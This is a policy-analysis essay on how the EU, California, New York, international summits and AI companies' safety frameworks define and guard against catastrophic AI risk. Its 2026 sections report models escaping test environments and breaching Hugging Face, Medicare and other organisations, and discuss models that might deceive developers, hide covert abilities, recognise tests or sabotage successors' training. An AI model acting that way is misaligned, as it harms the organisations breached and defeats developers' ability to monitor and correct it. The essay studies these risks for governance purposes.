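One could argue that the guidelines didn't need to mention catastrophe because 15 of the 21 covered safety, and a system that kills a million people is not safe. The European draft also had a principle of "do no harm", which covers extinction as well as lesser harms.

A general word like "safe" doesn't specify what to test. A company that sells a medical chatbot will check whether it recommends the right doses, and may honestly call it safe without checking whether it would help someone design a pathogen. British officials made a similar mistake when they treated influenza as representative of every kind of pandemic.

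Safety checks also usually look at one system in one place. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI to manage their drug supplies, and each system has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing badly in a given year. If the failures are independent, about one hospital will have a bad failure each year and its neighbours can help. If all the hospitals rely on the same model, and the risk comes from a single flaw in it, then once in 1,000 years on average they will all fail together. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases,

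1,000 × 0.001 = 1 a year,

and each hospital's own safety assessment would give the same figure. Only someone who looked at all the hospitals at once would see the possible catastrophe. Barrett and colleagues give this kind of correlated failure, across several high-stakes uses of one model, as an example of what developers should look for.

Barrett and colleagues also think catastrophic risk belongs with fairness, because catastrophes often hurt disadvantaged people most. That is a reason to mention disasters in a fairness principle, but fairness has the same limit as "safety". For example, a test for biased loan decisions won't find a flaw that could shut down every hospital.

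Mentioning catastrophic risk in an ethics framework achieves little by itself. Hagendorff describes an experiment in which 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers considered 11 ethical decisions at work. Those who had seen the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics answered no differently from those who had not. The decisions concerned everyday matters such as collecting users' data, but there is little reason to expect that a sentence about extinction would have had more effect.

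Guidelines can have more effect when other institutions use them. Barrett and colleagues point out that courts and insurers may treat NIST's advice as a measure of reasonable care, and that regulators sometimes turn voluntary standards into binding ones. A developer who ignored a written instruction to test for catastrophic misuse would then risk legal or financial consequences. EU lawmakers also referred to the European guidelines in the preamble to the AI Act of 2024.

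## How governments have written catastrophic AI risk into law and policy

The 2019 European ethics guidelines were not binding, so they could be vague about long-term risks. A law has to be more specific, because a company needs to know when a duty applies to it and a court may later have to decide whether the company met that duty. A law on catastrophic AI risk therefore needs a definition of catastrophe and an observable trigger, such as the size of a model or the report of an accident. The European Union, California and New York have all enacted such laws since 2024. Many other governments have relied on declarations and voluntary promises from companies.

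### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, dealt almost entirely with near-term harms. It based a company's duties on the intended use of its AI system. The Commission wanted to ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and to put strict requirements on "high-risk" ones, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Chatbots and deepfakes would need labels, and most other systems would face no new requirements. The rules would apply without proof that a particular system had harmed anyone, because the lawmakers had already judged the whole category.

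The EU's draft AI Act ranked uses of AI by risk, but a model that can write code, answer medical questions and plan an advertising campaign has no single use to rank. ChatGPT made this problem hard to ignore, and in December 2023 the European Parliament and national governments agreed to keep the ranking and add a second set of duties for general-purpose models themselves.

Lawmakers defined "risk" in the EU AI Act as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, which is close to expected loss, but they gave no figure for either. The heaviest duties on general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". A systemic risk is specific to the most capable models, can spread at scale, and can significantly affect the EU market, either because a model has wide reach or because of its foreseeable effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.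 The examples in the preamble include help with making weapons, loss of control, and a chain reaction that affects an entire city. They also include harmful bias and disinformation, so a near-term harm can count as systemic if it reaches enough people.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The amount of computation roughly indicates what a model can do but does not show that it is dangerous, so a developer may try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to dangers. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

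Independent experts wrote a code of practice, published in July 2025, that details how companies can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but Meta, which refused to sign, must still comply with the Act. Signatories agree to assess four risks in every case: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They decide for themselves what level of each risk is acceptable and must explain their criteria.

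The first draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the risks that every signatory must assess. The drafters later removed it but kept the catastrophic risks, which is rare in documents of this kind. The AI Act's high-risk rules separately cover biased hiring tools, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of those rules, originally due to start in August 2026, by up to 16 months.

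The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The bill that California's governor vetoed

The California Legislature tried a more demanding approach in *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. The bill's definition of "critical harm" included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage if they resulted from certain cyberattacks or from crimes that an AI model commits with little human supervision. Other harms of similar severity also counted. The bill did not define how many casualties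 were "mass".

SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a model, to have a way to shut it down completely, protect it against theft, and write a safety plan with a testing procedure. The developer could not then have released the model if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. It could therefore have had to withhold a model based on its own tests, even if the model had never hurt anyone. From 2026, it would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

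Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored where a system was used, and so put strict standards on even basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules informed by empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

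The objection about where a system is used is the weakest. Asking whether an AI system makes important decisions or handles sensitive data works well for a program that screens job applicants, but it would miss a person at home asking an ordinary chatbot how to make a pathogen.

Newsom vetoed the bill, but in the previous 30 days he had signed more than a dozen others addressing near-term harms, which he called "specific, known risks". In a California State Senate press release, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, called the veto a dangerous gamble because catastrophic threats from AI might emerge quickly.

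### What California and New York enacted

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Legislators defined "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

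- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The statute's threshold is low by the standards of the academic debate. Bostrom and Ćirković's clear case of a catastrophe was ten million deaths, 200,000 times the statute's figure. An AI disaster big enough to qualify may not be improbable. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put a 62% chance on a deadly or very costly AI event by 2050, though their question was not limited to the three kinds of conduct in the statute.

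The statute sets a numerical threshold for severity but not for probability. Suppose a developer believes its model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of helping someone cause a pandemic that kills ten million people. The expected loss is 1,000 deaths, but nobody can tell from the statute whether that probability is "material". The developer will make that judgment first, and a court might later disagree.

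Most near-term harms fall outside the definition, however many people they affect. If a medical chatbot gave fatal advice to 60 patients in different hospitals over a year, the deaths would not count, because they would not come from a single incident and bad advice is not one of the three kinds of conduct the definition covers. Legislators left such cases to other laws. The definition also excludes the slow accumulation of social damage that Kasirzadeh describes.

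California's SB 53 requires a developer with revenue above $500 million a year to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities. The developer must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. It may not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law does not ban the release of a dangerous model, and the developer chooses its own thresholds, so it can comply while accepting a risk that others would consider far too high.

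In an analysis for legislators, California Legislature staff described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Newsom's stated objections to the earlier bill explain the change only in part. He had complained that it left out small models, but SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its preamble acknowledges that smaller companies' models might one day pose a catastrophic risk. The biggest change was in how much the state demanded of developers.

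New York made a similar retreat. The legislature's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, passed in June 2025, would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amended version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's definition, including its threshold of 50 deaths.

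New York's amended law, in force from January 2027, is still somewhat tougher than California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that New York's financial regulator will be able to write further rules, a broad power that California's emergency office lacks. Large developers will also pay for the new oversight office. This might reduce the state's dependence on annual budgets, but the regulator will rely on money from the companies it supervises, as the Office of Thrift Supervision did.

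| Measure | Harm that counts | Trigger for the main duties | Time to report an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | No figure | Over 10²⁵ calculations in training, or designation | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | Over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million in training | 72 hours |
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Over 10²⁶ calculations, and revenue above $500 million | 15 days |
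| RAISE Act, as amended | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | 72 hours |

The European and American laws differ more in their penalties than in their definitions. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could face a European fine of up to $1.5 billion. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.002% of that revenue, and California's maximum is also $1 million per violation. A fine that small will not deter a company from releasing a profitable model, so the American laws depend on publicity, whistleblowers and what later legislators do with the information.

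The main purpose was to produce that information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, presents SB 53 as a way to ease the evidence dilemma: the state trusts companies to manage the risks, requires them to disclose how, and uses what it learns to write better rules. Verification is the weaker part so far, since California cannot demand an outside audit under SB 53, and Ziosi recommends that the state strengthen its ability to evaluate models. Expertise is also scarce. Thirteen people wrote the report, and one has since moved to the California emergency office and another to Anthropic.

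These laws may not last. Eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill in Congress that would override state laws for three years. States have continued to legislate anyway, and by October 2026 Illinois had also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

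### From Bletchley to New Delhi

While AI laws were taking shape, governments also issued non-binding declarations at a series of international summits. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. They also mentioned bias and privacy, but the meeting, called the AI Safety Summit, focused mainly on these frontier models.

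In Seoul the following May, ministers agreed to work on identifying thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They gave the example of a model that could meaningfully help a non-state group obtain chemical or biological weapons. Sixteen companies separately promised to publish their own thresholds. The Seoul texts came closest to specifying what evidence should trigger action, although governments left most of the detail to the companies.

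The emphasis changed at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. About 60 countries and organisations signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, whose priorities included wider access, jobs, energy use and avoiding concentrated markets. In the passage commending the earlier summits' work on safety, the only specific danger the signatories promised to keep addressing was to the reliability of information. The United States and Britain did not sign. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation, while the British government thought the statement dealt too little with national security.

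New Delhi hosted the AI Impact Summit a year later. More than 80 countries and organisations, this time including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed a declaration on spreading AI's benefits. Secure and trustworthy AI was one of its seven themes, alongside others such as access to computing power, skills and economic growth. The declaration relied on voluntary measures to make AI secure and trustworthy.

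A change of government in Washington and competition for AI investment explain this shift away from catastrophe better than the evidence does. Bengio's first full safety report, published days before the Paris summit, warned that capabilities were advancing faster than many experts had expected. The later summits also had more participants, many from countries where few people have access to advanced AI. Such countries can reasonably care more about getting the technology than about a disaster that a few American and Chinese companies might cause. Among near-term concerns, economic opportunity gained most from the change. Discrimination and surveillance did not replace catastrophe at the centre of the agenda.

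### Risk registers and emergency plans

Unlike declarations, which identify concerns, a risk register is supposed to guide what ministries prepare for. Britain added AI to its National Risk Register in August 2023, but as a "chronic" risk, meaning a continuing problem that gradually weakens society or the economy. The examples were misinformation and a loss of competitiveness. For sudden emergencies in the register, officials develop a reasonable worst-case scenario and score its likelihood and impact. They do neither for chronic risks, which the government moved into a separate document in 2025.

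Leaving AI out of the list of emergencies makes some sense, because the existing scenarios for disease and cyberattack cover much of the necessary preparation. If a terrorist used a chatbot to design a pathogen, hospitals would need the same beds and tests as in any other pandemic. The existing scenarios fit loss of control less well. If an AI agent were copying itself between data centres in several countries, someone would need a way to find the machines and the authority to disconnect them, and a plan for an ordinary cyberattack might provide neither. British plans before 2020 had a similar gap for a pandemic coronavirus.

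American planners have also fitted AI into existing categories. RAND's assessment under the 2022 law covered AI together with asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. In June 2024 the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, ran its first exercise on an AI security incident, with more than 50 specialists from government and industry, and in January 2025 it published a playbook for sharing information about such incidents. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 called for adding AI to the government's procedures for responding to cyber incidents. These steps are useful preparation for a hacked AI system, but none of them rehearses what to do if a developer can no longer stop its own system.

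California's SB 53 is unusual in sending AI incident reports to an agency that could act in an emergency. The Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires, will be among the first to hear of an AI emergency. But the law doesn't require the office to write a plan for an AI disaster.

### What moved governments in 2026

The first major warning of 2026 came from Anthropic's tests of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which showed a leap in hacking ability. In April the company decided on its own to withhold the model from general release and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage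 in finding them was unclear. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public with added safeguards.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts two actual incidents that followed. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In June, an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), in the magazine Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and the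 government began planning tighter rules.

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the EU's AI Office responded to the escapes by using its new legal powers to demand information from leading developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Its demands covered outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models could break out of their test environments. In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

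It is uncertain whether the law covers these escapes, a question that Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. The AI Act exempts research, and both escapes happened during tests, but the Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal work. If it loses that argument, European regulators will have little power over dangerous models until a company puts them on the market, which is a serious gap if the models can escape before then.

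On 29 September President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title is misleading because the administration now calls all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* According to Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The accord is voluntary, whereas SB 1047 would have required outside audits by law.

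The accord came soon after the summer's incidents, but the timing alone does not prove that they caused it. It was a notable step for an administration that had tried to limit state AI laws the previous December. Because the accord was voluntary, the administration could respond to the risk without giving up its preference for few binding rules.

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned in a statement on 30 November, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a proposed "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. A parliamentary committee asked for a dedicated British AI law in September, but Burnham has indicated that international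 principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

Lawmakers in Brussels and Sacramento relied on forecasts when they created legal powers and duties, acting before any AI disaster and mostly before the incidents of 2026. Incidents then gave officials a reason to use those powers, and gave governments without such powers a reason to ask for promises.

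Whether a law is proposed before or after an incident matters because legislation is slow. The AI Act took about five years and three months to get from the Commission's proposal to full powers over general-purpose models. If the Commission had waited for the Hugging Face breach before proposing a law, and moved at the same speed, it would have had those powers in late 2031. California's SB 53 took effect less than a year after it was introduced, but the state had already spent most of 2024 arguing over SB 1047.

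### Whether the warnings came in time

Judging by past pandemics, we would expect governments to do little until a disaster and then spend heavily for a few years. In 2026 they reacted to incidents that had caused little direct harm. This is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect, which is that small failures will expose a danger before a large one does. Ziosi likewise describes once-hypothetical risks as serious, documented concerns. Governments have had a usable warning about cyberattacks by AI agents, at least.

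Other AI dangers may not come with the same warning. An agent that breaks into a database leaves traces, and the victim can recover. Someone who used AI to make a pathogen might go undetected until people fell ill, and there may be no smaller biological attacks to learn from first. Progress on hacking incidents could even mislead officials into assuming that AI's dangers always show early signs.

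Warnings also have to reach someone who can act on them, and the one from Ohio did not before the Three Mile Island accident. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach about three months after it happened. California's 15-day and New York's 72-hour reporting deadlines are much shorter, but an incident like the Medicare breach might not fall under either law.

Both states define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Loss of control of a model, or theft of one, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which suggests damage on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls is the only category that requires no actual harm, but it counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially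 increased. An agent that escaped without deceiving anyone and broke into another organisation's computers without hurting anyone would probably not qualify.

The vetoed bill, SB 1047, had a better rule for reporting incidents. Developers would have had to report any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm because a model acted without a user's request, its weights escaped, or important controls failed. Companies could have argued over what "demonstrably" meant, but they would have had to report such incidents even if nobody had been hurt. Near misses are worth reporting because they are far more common than disasters and often have the same causes, which is why airlines and air traffic controllers have reported theirs to a confidential American system since 1976.

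California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer in the state's AI law. Legislators did not ask it to review the definition of an incident.

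## How AI companies decide which catastrophes to guard against

California and New York require large AI developers to publish a safety framework, but let each developer choose its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Each company therefore decides which catastrophes to test for and what to do if a test finds a danger. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

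### From a threat to a safeguard

An AI company starts with threat modelling, in which staff imagine different attackers and trace the steps each could take to cause severe harm with a model. For each danger it decides to cover, the company sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would be too dangerous without stronger safeguards. It then tests new models and applies those safeguards to any that reach the threshold.

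A model reaches one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) if it can give people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, significant help with a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's safeguards at this level include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and security against theft of the model. A higher threshold covers new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's few leading specialists.

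Safeguards can fail without anyone noticing. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a cybersecurity blog.

A framework also needs a rule for what happens if the safeguards aren't ready. Anthropic at first promised to pause development and deployment in that case, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, arguing that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now recommends safeguards for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following them alone. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the company for abandoning its promise to slow down or stop, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended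 the change as necessary for flexibility.

Anthropic's reasoning has merit, since a company that takes precautions alone can fall behind its competitors. But outsiders can no longer predict from the policy what Anthropic will do if a model crosses a threshold without the safeguards in place. It may still slow down. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing some training to improve safety after that year's incidents.

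### Which dangers qualify

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, covered a possible outcome only if it passed four tests:

- plausible: Meta could identify a chain of causes leading to it
- catastrophic: the harm would be devastating and on a large scale
- "net new": nobody could bring it about with existing tools and without frontier AI
- instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or could not feasibly repair it.

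In April 2025, OpenAI adopted nearly the same tests in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* and added a fifth, that the danger must be measurable. A danger must pass all five, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

A pathogen that a novice could make only with AI's help easily passes Meta's tests. Discrimination in hiring fails the "net new" test because employers discriminated long before AI. The gradual collapse of trust in Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario might eventually do as much damage as a pandemic, but because it would not happen all at once, it would qualify only if someone could show in advance that it would be irreparable. Mass unemployment would probably fail for the same reason.

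There is a good argument for treating sudden harms differently. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, justifies special measures for some risks partly because their effects could be instantaneous or irreversible (*FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds*, 2025). If a harm develops slowly, people may have time to respond, but only if someone is watching for it, and by the time they notice it may be hard to reverse. For example, if a country's hospitals gradually came to depend on one AI model, they might discover a serious flaw in it and be unable to switch to another for months.

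OpenAI's measurability test excludes the dangers that researchers understand least, however severe they might be, whereas Weitzman's argument about fat tails implies that such dangers should get extra weight. OpenAI does put several of them in "research categories", for which it is developing threat models and tests. These include models that copy themselves, undermine safeguards, or deliberately do badly in tests. A sincerely uncertain institution would fund this kind of research. However, OpenAI has not set thresholds for these categories, so a worrying result would not automatically require a safeguard.

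Legal requirements have since led OpenAI to address some of the risks that its tests left out. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 and said it would manage the risk through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. But the European code of practice requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for its legal duties, covers both.

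Any list of catastrophic risks can miss a danger that nobody has imagined. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* makes this objection and adds that companies have limited tools for tracking even the dangers they do list. To look for dangers missing from their lists, companies can pay people to search for abilities in their models that nobody has asked about.

### Loss of control and near-term harms

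The frameworks of the three leading American developers differ more on loss of control than on near-term harms.

| Company and version | Loss of control | Near-term harms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 (July 2026) | A threshold for models that could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Left to its usage policy and research on AI's effects on society |
| OpenAI, 2 (April 2025) | Mostly in research categories, without thresholds | Left to rules for its models and products |
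| Google DeepMind, 3.0 (September 2025) | Thresholds for reasoning abilities that might let a model undermine human control | Includes manipulation that causes severe harm, but leaves most other harms to general policies |

Anthropic's threshold depends on both what a model can do and how people use it. A model reaches the threshold if people rely on it heavily, give it access to sensitive systems, and cannot rule out that it could act deceptively. For now, Anthropic expects this to apply mainly inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with evidence about their safety.

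OpenAI's framework offers some protection against a misaligned model. But according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against misalignment. A model that was poor at hacking but good at deceiving its developers might therefore not trigger those safeguards.

All three companies leave most near-term harms out of these frameworks. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, a far higher threshold than California's 50 deaths or serious injuries. The frameworks give the public thresholds and regular reports for catastrophic risks, but no comparable commitments for most near-term harms. This does not prove that the companies neglect those harms, because other teams may have plenty of staff working on them.

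### How twelve frameworks scored

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, scored all twelve frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) used 65 weighted criteria, based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to assess how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and assign responsibility for them. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

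All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most scored close to zero on looking for unknown dangers. For loss of control, companies typically described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they had. Phrases such as "may consider" left them free to decide later whether to pause. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

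Stelling and colleagues scored written promises, so a company with careful staff but a vague document would score poorly. They also checked only whether a commitment was present, without judging its quality. One of them, Siméon Campos, had led the earlier work that supplied the benchmark, so the scores partly reflect how closely companies followed SaferAI's idea of good practice. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its 34% score does not apply to the current version.

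A company that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. It could have done so by copying promises its competitors had already made, without waiting for a scientific advance.

### Why companies rarely set numerical risk limits

Nuclear regulators in the United States use a benchmark of one case of core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. With about 440 reactors worldwide, that rate would mean one case about every 23 years. The record up to 2011 was about one case per 2,900 years of operation, more than three times the benchmark rate. Anyone can make this comparison because the benchmark is a number and people can count cases of core damage.

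Damage to a nuclear reactor's core is only a step towards a disaster, since a strong containment building can still keep the radiation in. Engineers can estimate the probability of core damage from the failure rates of a plant's parts, but AI developers have no comparable data for the path to a catastrophe. They can test whether a model answers dangerous questions, but the risk also depends on how many people would misuse the answers, what else those people would need, and whether anyone would stop them. A capability threshold lets a company act on test results without estimating these other factors.

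Companies use numbers in some capability thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes AI progress doubling in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Suppose that computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, so that effective computing power grows 9-fold. At twice that rate, two years' progress would happen in one, and effective computing power would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, because some research might still have to wait for computers or experiments.

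Even a numerical threshold can be hard to judge. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. The public cannot easily check such judgments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help other developers move faster.

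Stelling and colleagues argue that AI companies should state their limits on risk as a probability and a severity. A company that sets no limit still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders cannot see that level or tell whether it has risen. Suppose a company promised to keep the chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people below 1 in 10,000 a year. The expected loss could then be as high as 100 deaths a year, and the public could debate whether that was acceptable. A regulator could also add up the risks from different companies. If ten companies each had a separate 1-in-10,000 risk, the total would be about 1 in 1,000 a year, or almost 10% over a century.

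The main argument against such limits is that nobody could tell whether a company had met them. Even for a failure that researchers can reproduce in a test, they would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 10,000. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and attackers keep trying new methods. A company could instead calculate a low probability by choosing convenient assumptions, and the resulting number can make a bad decision look rigorous. The owner of the Fukushima nuclear plant and its regulator both used small probabilities to excuse inaction.

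Numerical limits are more practical for events short of a catastrophe, such as an agent escaping from a test environment or a classifier letting a dangerous request through. Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for safeguards. For example, a company could promise that its classifiers will block 99.9% of a standard set of dangerous requests once a model reaches a certain score on a test of biological knowledge. Outsiders could check whether the company had kept this promise, although the check would not estimate the risk of a pandemic.

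### What a lack of evidence is worth

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) based the new rating on several claims, including that the company's models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly and that its tests were very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment. Anthropic also argued that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent most of the catastrophic harm that misalignment could cause.

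Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

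The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but removed nothing. METR (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in May about a different part of the previous report, finding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from automated research.

A test that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found a real problem. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerously misaligned, and its tests would detect this 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance falls to

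(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 2.2%.

If the tests detected just 20% of such models, the same clean result would lower the chance only to 8.2%. METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods therefore make its test results less reassuring, even though they are not evidence that the models are misaligned.

Limited capabilities can still keep the overall risk low. If a misaligned model had only a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the 8.2% chance of misalignment would mean a total risk of about 0.008%. If a more capable successor had the same test results for misalignment but a 1-in-10 chance of causing a catastrophe, the total would be about 0.8%, a hundred times higher. Evidence that today's models are too weak to cause a catastrophe is therefore a poor guide to the risk from next year's models.

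Measuring those capabilities is also difficult because a model might hide them. Anthropic acknowledged that its models might have stronger covert abilities than it believed, that these abilities might change suddenly in larger models, and that models might recognise tests more often than it thought. Cotra adds that a model may do well on alignment tests only because training has taught it to. She thinks it is hard to say confidently how high the risk could be, even over the next few months.

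Under Anthropic's policy, developers can rely heavily on the argument that a model's capabilities are limited while the danger is merely plausible. As the danger becomes harder to rule out, they should add evidence from monitoring, restrictions on models' access, and tests of whether models tend to deceive people. The policy does not specify how capable a model must be before the argument from limited capabilities is no longer enough.
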